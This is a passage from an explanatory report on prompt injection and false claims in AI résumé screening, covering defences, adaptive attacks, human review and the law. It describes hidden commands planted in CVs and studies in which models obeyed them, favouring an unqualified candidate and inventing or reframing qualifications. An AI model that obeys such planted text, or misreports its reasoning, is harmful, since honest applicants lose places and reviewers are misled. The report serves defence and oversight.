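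Estimates of the loss in usefulness vary widely. Much of the evidence concerns CaMeL, which implements the dual LLM pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites tests on a standard set of office tasks in which CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text and only moderately less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newer attacks and found that CaMeL reduced their success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of its tasks. The detector PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept usefulness at 90%. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the two may differ in security by only a couple of cases.

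*INFUSE* (2026) found no clear gain in security from a CaMeL-style control or from another system that restricts an agent's permissions. The permission system also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which usefulness was measured. The tests used simplified adaptations of both systems, so the results may not hold for the originals.

None of these tests involved hiring. Ranking résumés should suit such designs better than most office work, because the steps are the same for every applicant and don't depend on what the applicant wrote. An agent that negotiates interview times or answers unexpected questions would probably lose more of its usefulness.

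### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can see what fails and try something else, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

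The most demanding recent test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for text that would make a model take an unrelated action. The agents had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Three open-weight models withstood the attack in only 1% of scenarios. Less capable attacking models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts.

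The researchers chose harmless actions so that a model couldn't resist merely by recognizing danger, which makes the test more relevant to résumés than most. But they measured whether the model took a particular action, not whether it changed a judgment, and they switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. They conclude that developers should not rely on making the model itself more resistant.

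Defences outside the model have generally held up better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive attacker against a chatbot guarding secret codes. Markers around the user's text failed after about 840 attempts, and every other defence that depended on the model also failed eventually. A simple program that checked each reply for the secrets before sending it let nothing through in 15,000 attempts. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such systems, but the result is plausible because nothing an attacker writes can change the program's rule. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives preliminary support from a test of another such defence, which let through 4.2% of fixed attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones.

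A recruiting agent could use the same kind of check to keep other candidates' names out of an email. This kind of check can't verify a rating, because an undeserved "strong match" looks identical to a deserved one. Outside controls are therefore much better at protecting data and actions than at protecting scores.

An ordinary applicant never sees a score, so they can't learn from hundreds of failures as these attackers did. The risk would grow if someone refined a text on a publicly available model and then sold it to people applying to employers that use the same model. A fixed test is a reasonable guide to how a screener handles the commands applicants copy today, but not to how it would handle a text refined in this way.

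### Checking whether a claim is true

Even a screener that perfectly separates instructions from data would still count false claims as evidence, such as Joan's claim to hold a payroll certificate that she doesn't have. An employer can remove hidden claims along with other hidden text, but it has to verify the visible ones.

A candidate whose résumé contains a false claim may not have meant to lie. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes how an AI tool that improves a résumé can invent a certification, and the next tool then bases an interview question on it. The résumés in its tests had no names, and the software made up names in 6 of 60 fully automated outputs. Employers' own systems can cause the same problem. Zhao and Wei warn that using a model to fill out sparse résumés can turn a plausible guess into false evidence about someone's life. An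 employer that finds a false claim should check the original file before blaming the candidate.

Verification means comparing the claim with a source the candidate doesn't control. The hospital group could ask the awarding body about Joan's certificate and her former employer about her dates and job title, using contact details it found independently. A skill is harder to confirm through records, but a short supervised payroll exercise would show whether she has it. A second AI model that reads the same résumé can't verify the claim, because it also relies on what Joan wrote.

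Checking every claim by every applicant would cost too much, so the employer could focus on claims that affect who gets an interview. It could mark Joan's certificate as unknown and score her again. If she stays in the top five, the check can wait until later in the process, but if she drops to eighth, the employer should check the certificate before it settles the interview list. If the claim turns out to be false, the employer should invite the next person in the ranking so that Derek doesn't lose his place because of it.

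Checking claims against outside sources won't catch every false one. An awarding body can confirm a certificate, but few former employers will say whether a candidate "led" a project or merely worked on it. Some honest claims are also hard to confirm, for example when a company has closed or its records are in another country. If the system treats unconfirmed claims as false, it will reject honest people whose records it can't obtain. It should mark such claims as unknown and give the candidate another way to demonstrate the skill.

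## Does a human reviewer catch a manipulated recommendation?

A recruiter who compares a recommendation with the résumé behind it has a fair chance of noticing a problem. But many recruiters see only a score, a summary and a shortlist, and seldom look at the candidates the software left out. Employers still rely heavily on human review. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which four out of five organizations using AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without it.

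Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters about their use of generative AI. Most felt that they alone controlled hiring decisions. Yet one said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% of candidates approved by an AI agent on to an interview, and another saw no need to double-check the candidates her filter had removed. A third, who passes AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager, said that people very rarely go back to the transcripts. The recruiter with the agent felt in control because "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do", which isn't true if the bot follows a command hidden in a candidate's data.

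The recruiters distrusted résumés that matched the advertisement too well, sounded too polished or had certain words in bold. These are mostly the wrong signs, because a résumé with white text can look ordinary. The distrust mainly hurts people who polished their résumés openly. Surati and colleagues chose people who already used generative AI, and few of those they contacted agreed to talk, so the interviews can't show how common this distrust is.

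### A persuasive case for the wrong candidate

In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) looked at what a recruiter would read after a hidden command had worked. Two versions of Qwen 3 30B, one standard and one reasoning, had to recommend one of three invented candidates for a data science job in Mannheim. The job required a master's degree or PhD and expert knowledge of Python and SQL. Anika Sharma had a PhD and the right skills, and Michael Chen was qualified but weaker. Jonas Becker had a business degree with a poor grade and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. With honest CVs, both versions recommended Sharma.

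Wirth then hid a command in Becker's CV to select him and portray the other candidates negatively, and both versions followed it. The standard version credited Becker with Python, which his CV didn't mention, and made up a move into a technical career. The reasoning version invented no skills, but wrote that Becker, a native German speaker, would fit in best, and called Sharma's research "narrowly focused". A recruiter can catch the false Python claim by searching the CV, but can't use the CV to disprove an opinion about cultural fit.

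In a harder test, the hidden text supplied specific arguments, some absurd, such as presenting the poor grade as a strength. The standard version used several of these arguments but left out the grade. The reasoning version included the grade, but it also revealed the manipulation by writing that Becker's basic SQL was "reframed as" something more impressive.

This is a qualitative case study of one model family, and Wirth didn't measure how often each outcome occurs. No recruiters read the recommendations, so the claim that the reasoning version's argument is harder to see through is Wirth's own judgment. Anyone who opened Becker's CV would easily see that he lacks the required degree. The same argument would be much harder to question if he had a master's degree and slightly less experience than Sharma.

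The reasoning version's working notes also contained a plan to make Becker look good and the others look bad. An employer that can see and store such notes could search them for signs of manipulation. Finding none wouldn't prove that the decision wasn't manipulated, though, because research cited by Wirth shows that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer.

### Do the stated reasons give it away?

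Roy and colleagues checked whether models' reasons still fitted the evidence after someone asked for a different decision, either from inside the organization or through text in the résumé. These requests reversed 93 of 2,191 decisions across the four models, and the justification for every reversed decision had a new problem.

In some cases, the model changed a missing qualification from "not met" to "met" and supplied an explanation. In others, it returned the opposite of the decision its reasons supported. Software can catch that contradiction by checking the decision against the listed requirements, but someone has to read the résumé to catch a false "met".

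The 100% figure is less surprising than it looks because the candidate's qualifications and the hiring rule stayed the same, so a reversed decision could hardly be consistent with both. The result still suggests that an employer should make the screener justify each requirement separately, which leaves less room for an argument like the one about Becker's cultural fit.

Eight of the 2,098 unchanged decisions (0.4%) had new problems in their justifications, five from MiniMax-M3 and three from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A reviewer who looks only for suspicious decisions would miss these problems. The false assessments would then stay in the candidates' files, where they could affect later searches.

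### How far do people follow the recommendation?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States choose candidates for 16 occupations. The participants came from an online research panel and didn't have to be recruiters. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified (two white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. The first round had no AI advice. In the others, simulated AI recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, which meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

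Without advice or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With severely biased advice, most of the candidates they chose were from the favoured group about 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the job and the direction of the bias. With moderate bias, their choices closely matched the AI's. For example, when the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor followed them in some conditions.

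Participants made less stereotyped choices if they first took an implicit association test, which measured their unconscious associations between race and social status. The university's summary reports a 13% reduction in bias, but none of the direct comparisons between groups of participants was statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. A test about race also seems unlikely to help anyone notice hidden text.

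The experiment probably overstates how readily people would accept a manipulated recommendation. The AI only broke ties between equally good candidates and never recommended the unqualified one, so participants lost nothing by following it. However, participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), and Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds as a sign of inattention. With about a minute per résumé, some people will miss an obvious lack of qualifications even when no AI has misled them.

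In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) ran a similar experiment and found that a biased assistant influenced people less. Their 294 participants chose one candidate from each pair, with advice from an assistant that favoured either men or women. When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the advice 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only eight reported noticing the gender bias, but the question was optional, so others may have noticed it too.

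Some participants also saw an explanation of what would have changed the recommendation, such as a better education score. When participants later chose without the assistant, those who had seen no explanations leaned towards its bias. Those who had seen explanations leaned against it, so the explanations affected their judgment without simply correcting it.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which professionals were much less willing to follow an AI. In 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants and were paid according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They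 were as likely to follow an AI that used gender and nationality as one that ignored both.

Scepticism like this protects an employer only if reviewers overrule bad advice more often than good advice. Suppose a reviewer rejects 45% of recommendations regardless of their quality, and one of the 100 candidates on a list got there by manipulation. The reviewer would probably accept that candidate and reject about 45 honest ones. The professionals asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

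More encouragingly, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the results fairer.

None of these experiments included hidden text. Bias often shows up only as a pattern across many decisions, but a manipulated résumé contains specific evidence that a reviewer could find by examining the file.

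### What should the reviewer check?

Roy and colleagues write that human reviewers need access to the source evidence, a defined task and the authority to act on mistakes. The table shows measures that could meet these needs and how strong the support is for each.

| Measure | What it could reveal or prevent | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the page beside the extracted text | Hidden text | Partly tested: Zhang and colleagues' reviewers confirmed cases this way, but usually started from a flagged excerpt |
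| Show the evidence for each requirement | Invented skills and false "met" marks | Partly tested: Roy and colleagues found such errors, but not whether recruiters notice them |
| Allow more time for each candidate | Mistakes that a quick reading misses | Tested for gender balance, not for manipulation |
| Check a sample of rejected candidates | Good people whom the screener underrates | Reasoning only |
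| Look again at candidates near the cut-off | Places decided by small differences in score | Reasoning only |
| Approve messages before they go out | Odd content or other people's data | Reasoning from known incidents |
| Keep logs | How a bad recommendation came about | Reasoning only |
| Give reviewers authority to overrule | Errors that a reviewer sees but can't correct | Reasoning, plus the professionals' request for guidance |

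The shortlist is the best place to start checking. Suppose the hospital group interviews five of its 200 applicants, and a hidden command moves Joan Pettit up to first place and Derek Oyelaran down to sixth. Reviewing the candidates near the cut-off again would show that Derek is a good candidate, but not that Joan cheated. A random sample of 20 rejected candidates would include Derek only about one time in ten. If the recruiter compares the page with the extracted text for all five people on the shortlist, they will find Joan's command. Scoring her again with the command removed could then return Derek to the shortlist without anyone having to review the rejected candidates.

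Checking rejected candidates can reveal that a screener regularly overlooks a qualification, or that an applicant's CV contains a command disparaging the others, as Becker's did. The reviewer should read the rejected résumés before seeing the scores, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment chose evenhandedly without advice.

Extra scrutiny near the cut-off is useful because a small difference in score may mean little. The right range to examine depends on the model. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 out of 100 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

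For outreach, the recruiter should see each message beside the profile that the agent used to write it. A recruiter who approved 50 messages with one click would miss another message containing a flan recipe.

A useful log would include the original file, the extracted text, the full prompt, the model's version and reasons, and any change the reviewer made. It would also show how often each reviewer overrules the screener. A low rate could mean either that the screener is accurate or that the reviewer approves every recommendation. The employer can find out which by adding a few test résumés with known manipulation and counting how many the reviewer catches.

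### How much time does it take?

Wirth cites reports that corporate job postings attract hundreds of applicants within hours and that technical ones often attract thousands. Reviewing 1,000 applications would take 83 hours at five minutes each and almost 17 at one minute each. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that a minute isn't enough for careful reading.

Selective review is much cheaper. Suppose the employer shortlists 20 of the 1,000 and a detector flags ten résumés, about the 1% rate at hireEZ. These are rough times for each part:

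- 20 shortlisted candidates at five minutes each: 100 minutes
- 10 flagged résumés at five minutes each: 50 minutes
- 50 randomly chosen rejected candidates at two minutes each: 100 minutes

The total is a little over four hours. If 5% of the screener's rejections were wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). At 1%, the chance would be only about 40%, so an employer that fills many similar jobs should combine its samples.

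Four hours is manageable for most vacancies, but it uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and managers were pressing some of them to use AI to be more productive. If a manager adds these checks without reducing the number of vacancies each recruiter handles, recruiters will probably approve recommendations without opening the file.

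## What does the law require of employers, vendors and candidates?

As of December 2026, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the American states and cities with the best-known laws on hiring software do not specifically require employers to check applications for hidden text. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Starting December 2, 2027, it will require recruitment software to resist manipulated inputs. Most of the other rules concern discrimination, notice and explanations, so they don't always help an applicant who loses a place to someone who hid a command in their application.

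### Recruitment software under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies its main duties only to "high-risk" systems. These include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates (Annex III, point 4). Lawmakers reasoned that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

A vendor can avoid the high-risk label if its software does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, interpret this exception. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Employment Spotlight* that adding a human to the process doesn't by itself change the classification. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test is whether the software materially influences the decision,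 even if a recruiter formally makes it. By that test, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant would probably be high-risk, even though recruiters decide who advances. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking candidates by their suitability for a job almost always involves profiling.

The Act divides the duties between the provider (usually the vendor), which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer (usually the employer), which uses it.

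The provider must make human oversight possible. Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to detect anomalies, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the duty to enable this awareness falls on providers. A vendor could arguably comply by displaying a warning, but that wouldn't help a recruiter who never sees the text the model read.

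Under *Article 15*, the provider must also ensure that the system can withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit its weaknesses and change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include ways to prevent and detect inputs designed to make the model err. The article seems to cover a command in a résumé, because the employer invites Joan Pettit to apply for its payroll job but doesn't authorize her to choose her own rating.

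Data injection is harder to classify under Article 15. Hidden skills exploit the difference between the extracted text and the visible page, which is arguably a vulnerability. A false certificate in ordinary black type exploits only the employer's trust, and a screener that accepts it is working as designed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes deliberate attacks from ordinary differences between real inputs and the data that developers tested. An honest résumé with unusual formatting belongs in the second group, and Article 15 separately requires systems to cope with errors and inconsistencies. A vendor that stops hidden commands by rejecting many odd-looking files could therefore meet one requirement of the article but fall short of another.

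*Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell candidates that it is using one, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system. An employer that learned its screener regularly followed candidates' instructions would have to consider whether this indicated such a risk.

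Article 26 also requires employers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only as far as they control that data. An employer doesn't control what Joan writes, and a representative set of applications may well include a few with hidden text. This provision is therefore a weak basis for a duty to screen résumés for manipulation.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

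These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems as well as Articles 14, 15 and 26.

If a vendor puts a system on the market before December 2, 2027, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model behind a screener might count as such a change, but the amendment doesn't address that case. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 15 and 26, which could settle what resistance to manipulation means for a résumé screener.

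Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the people on whom they use the system. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. Teaching recruiters about hidden text would be a sensible way to meet the duty, but the Act doesn't require it. The Act also allows member states to adopt rules that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

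### Decisions that software makes alone

Until December 2027, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives candidates more protection than the AI Act does. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right doesn't apply if the candidate explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary to enter into a contract, or if national or EU law authorizes it. Under the first two exceptions, candidates can still put their case, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

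Article 22 may still apply to an employer whose recruiter approves a list without looking at it. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a vendor's score could be the decision if a recruiter always interviews the five highest-scoring candidates and reads nobody else's file. The case concerned loans, so a court would still have to decide how far it applies to hiring.

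A candidate subject to such a decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, which covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. According to AlgoSoc, the AI Act right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. It is unclear whether candidates can use it yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of August 2, 2026, but the right depends on a system being high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for that classification don't apply until December 2027.

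The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22. It permits more solely automated decisions but keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, has also audited companies that make AI recruitment tools, and published its findings in November 2024 with almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The regulator's main concerns were fairness and excessive data collection, not manipulation by candidates.

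### State and city laws in the United States

No federal statute deals specifically with AI in hiring, but general discrimination law applies. An employer can break it without intending to, through "disparate impact", which means that a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Several states and New York City have added rules for software:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Does it cover manipulation by candidates? |
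| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | A yearly independent bias audit, a public summary and notice to candidates | No, it concerns differences by sex, race and ethnicity |
| California, civil-rights regulations | In effect since October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems, and records kept for four years | No, although the records could help to reveal it |
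| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | In effect since January 2026 | No discriminatory effects from AI, and notice that the employer uses it | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Notice, disclosure after an adverse outcome, records and human review | Not directly, but a review could uncover it |

New York's audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups:

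impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a screener selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. If Joan's hidden command then puts her in Derek Oyelaran's place, the screener selects 39 men and 37 women, and the ratio rises to about 0.95. The manipulation makes the audit result look better. An audit would reveal a problem only if manipulation worsened the selection rates of whole groups.

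California's regulations treat bias testing as relevant evidence when an employer defends itself against a discrimination claim. From January 1, 2027, the state's separate privacy rules are due to apply to businesses that already use automated hiring decisions. These rules require notice and give people access to information about decisions in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. An employer may therefore fall outside the privacy rules if a recruiter studies each file and can change the outcome.

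Colorado's law could do more for a displaced applicant. It replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. According to Ogletree, it covers job applicants and any technology that materially influences an employment decision. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that an adverse outcome is a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity, which would probably include a rejection. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists human review among the law's main elements. Someone reviewing Derek's rejection might ask who had ranked above him and why, but the law doesn't say that the reviewer must inspect the other applicants' files.

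The starting date is uncertain. Skadden notes that it depends on Colorado's attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, and that a federal task force has orders to challenge state AI laws.

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact claims has also shrunk. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates job discrimination, told its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. An Amazon driver sued over the closure of her case, but a judge dismissed the lawsuit that November because she lacked standing. Applicants can still sue employers directly, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, on the law firm Duane Morris's blog.

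### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of a vendor's liability began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform, and all of the employers had rejected him, often within minutes. He sued none of the employers, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). He argued that Workday acted as their agent and was therefore subject to federal discrimination law.

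In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on that theory. Judge Rita Lin found that Workday wasn't an "employment agency", because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. But according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. This reasoning depends on what the software does, so a vendor can't avoid it just by stating in a contract that the customer makes all decisions.

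In May 2025, the court allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over who had allegedly been denied a recommendation by Workday's system, as Fisher Phillips reported in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). The ruling was preliminary, and the court didn't find that the software was biased. Workday has since argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reported, but the California district court rejected it in 2017. If Workday's argument wins, the nationwide age claim will fail even if the software disadvantaged older applicants.

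Two rulings from 2026 matter more for manipulation. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing wrote in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a third, from March, decided "not much". On May 29, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. An applicant who suspected that hidden text had distorted a ranking could have the same difficulty getting evidence, since the vendor's tests might be privileged and the other résumés would belong to the employer.

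On June 22, Judge Lin let claims against Workday under California's discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. She disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The plaintiffs allege that Workday runs its screening from its California headquarters, so people who live and apply elsewhere may also be able to use California law. FMG Law reads the ruling as a sign that courts may not accept a vendor's defence that it doesn't make the final decision.

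The June ruling concerned what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has found Workday liable. The case is also about discrimination, not security. If the plaintiffs' theory prevails, a vendor could be liable for a screener that disadvantages older applicants, but not necessarily for one that follows an outsider's instructions and disadvantages applicants at random.

### Can hidden text be misrepresentation?

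A misrepresentation is, roughly, a false statement of fact that leads someone to make an agreement. Whether hidden text qualifies depends on what it contains:

- **An invented job or certificate** is a false statement, and hiding it doesn't make it less false. It also suggests that the applicant knew it wouldn't survive a reading.
- **A true skill in white type** isn't a false statement, although an employer may dislike the concealment.
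- **A bare command to approve the applicant** states no fact, so the ordinary law of misrepresentation fits it poorly.
- **A false notice that the employer has dropped a requirement, or that the applicant has already passed**, does state a fact. It may be the clearest deception of all, because the applicant is pretending to speak for the employer.

In English criminal law, a candidate who hides a false claim in an application can make a false representation even if no person reads it. The Fraud Act 2006 covers representations submitted to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The prosecution must also prove that the candidate acted dishonestly and intended to gain money, such as a salary, or other property, or to cause a loss.

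Candidates have been convicted for lies in the visible text of their applications. Jon Andrewes became chief executive of an English hospice after inventing degrees and experience, and later pleaded guilty to fraud-related charges. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court restored an order confiscating about £97,000 from him. His case is at the upper end of the risk, because his lies were far more serious than padding a résumé with a few keywords and he kept the job for years.

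The closest ruling on hidden commands comes from outside employment. Mintz reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers who used white text in a petition to tell the court's AI not to challenge it. A job seeker is unlikely to face a similar fine, because lawyers owe courts special duties that applicants don't owe employers. A command that made an agent disclose other candidates' data would be more serious and might break computer misuse laws.

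An employer seldom needs to prove misrepresentation to turn an applicant down. It can generally refuse someone for dishonesty as long as it doesn't discriminate. In most of the United States it can also dismiss an employee without giving a reason, but in Britain and much of the EU it may need a fair reason and a fair procedure. An employer would be in a stronger position if its application form told candidates not to include hidden text and asked them to confirm that they hadn't. This rule would also cover hidden text that only gives the AI a command or lists skills the candidate really has, which may not count as misrepresentation.

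### The legal risk of rejecting on a flag

An employer that automatically rejects every applicant flagged for manipulation may break the law. If no person looks at the file, the rejection is a solely automated decision with a significant effect, so in the EU it must fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The consent exception is doubtful when applicants must consent to be considered for a job. The necessity exception is also doubtful, because a person would need to review only about 1% of résumés.

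False alarms can also lead to discrimination claims. If a detector regularly misread letters outside the English alphabet, as PhantomLint sometimes did, automatic rejection could exclude more applicants of some national origins. An employer that hadn't tested the detector would struggle to justify this. An employer could also face a defamation claim if it tells others that an applicant cheated when a template or recruitment agency added the flagged text.

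When an employer finds an injection, the Ohio Employer Law Blog advises stopping the affected workflow, preserving the evidence and logs, and establishing what the AI accessed, disclosed, changed or recommended. Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace* adds that an employer will want a paper trail if someone later challenges a hiring decision. The record should include the applicant's reply, since that may be the only evidence of who added the text.

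### When Derek loses his interview

Suppose, as before, that Joan's hidden command pushes Derek to sixth place, the hospital group interviews only five people, and a recruiter approves the list without opening any files.

In most places, nobody has a specific legal duty to notice Joan's command. From December 2027, an EU vendor would have to make its screener appropriately resistant to it, and the hospital group would need a competent person overseeing the screener. Neither duty guarantees that anyone will catch her. The vendor can defend itself by showing that its protections were appropriate to the risk, and the employer by showing that it trained and supported its reviewer. The employer's defence would be considerably weaker if the reviewer approved the list without reading it. In the United States, the hospital group could miss the command without breaking any of the laws in the table,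 if it met their other requirements.

Derek may be able to get an explanation, but it might not help him. In the EU, the hospital group would have to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. It could truthfully reply that the software ranked him sixth on experience and skills and that it interviewed five people. It couldn't explain a command it never found, and if it did find one, data-protection law would limit what it could tell him about Joan. In Colorado, he could receive a disclosure and ask for human review. In most other states, a private employer can reject him without giving a detailed reason.

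Derek is even less likely to get compensation. To claim discrimination, he would have to connect his loss to a protected characteristic such as age or race, and one hidden command doesn't do that. If older applicants lost places more often because younger ones used hidden text more, he might have a disparate-impact claim, but he would need data on many applications, which the plaintiffs in Mobley have struggled to get. If he won in Colorado, the vendor and the employer would each be liable according to its fault. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that the new law also voids contract terms that would shield either from the cost of its own discrimination.

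In the EU, Derek could argue that the software made the decision alone because the recruiter's approval was a formality. If a court agreed and none of the exceptions applied, he could seek damages under the GDPR, but he would have to prove that he had suffered harm. He had lost only an interview, and at least four other people would have been competing with him for the job. Under the AI Act, a regulator could fine the vendor or the hospital group up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Derek would receive none of it.

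Joan owes the hospital group honesty about her qualifications, but she made no statement to Derek and has no contract with him, so he would have difficulty suing her. The hospital group could withdraw her interview. It might also have a claim against the vendor if their contract promised protection against manipulated applications, and it should settle whether the contract includes that protection before buying the software. If the hospital group discovers the command before filling the job, it can still interview Derek, which would cost much less than any of these claims.
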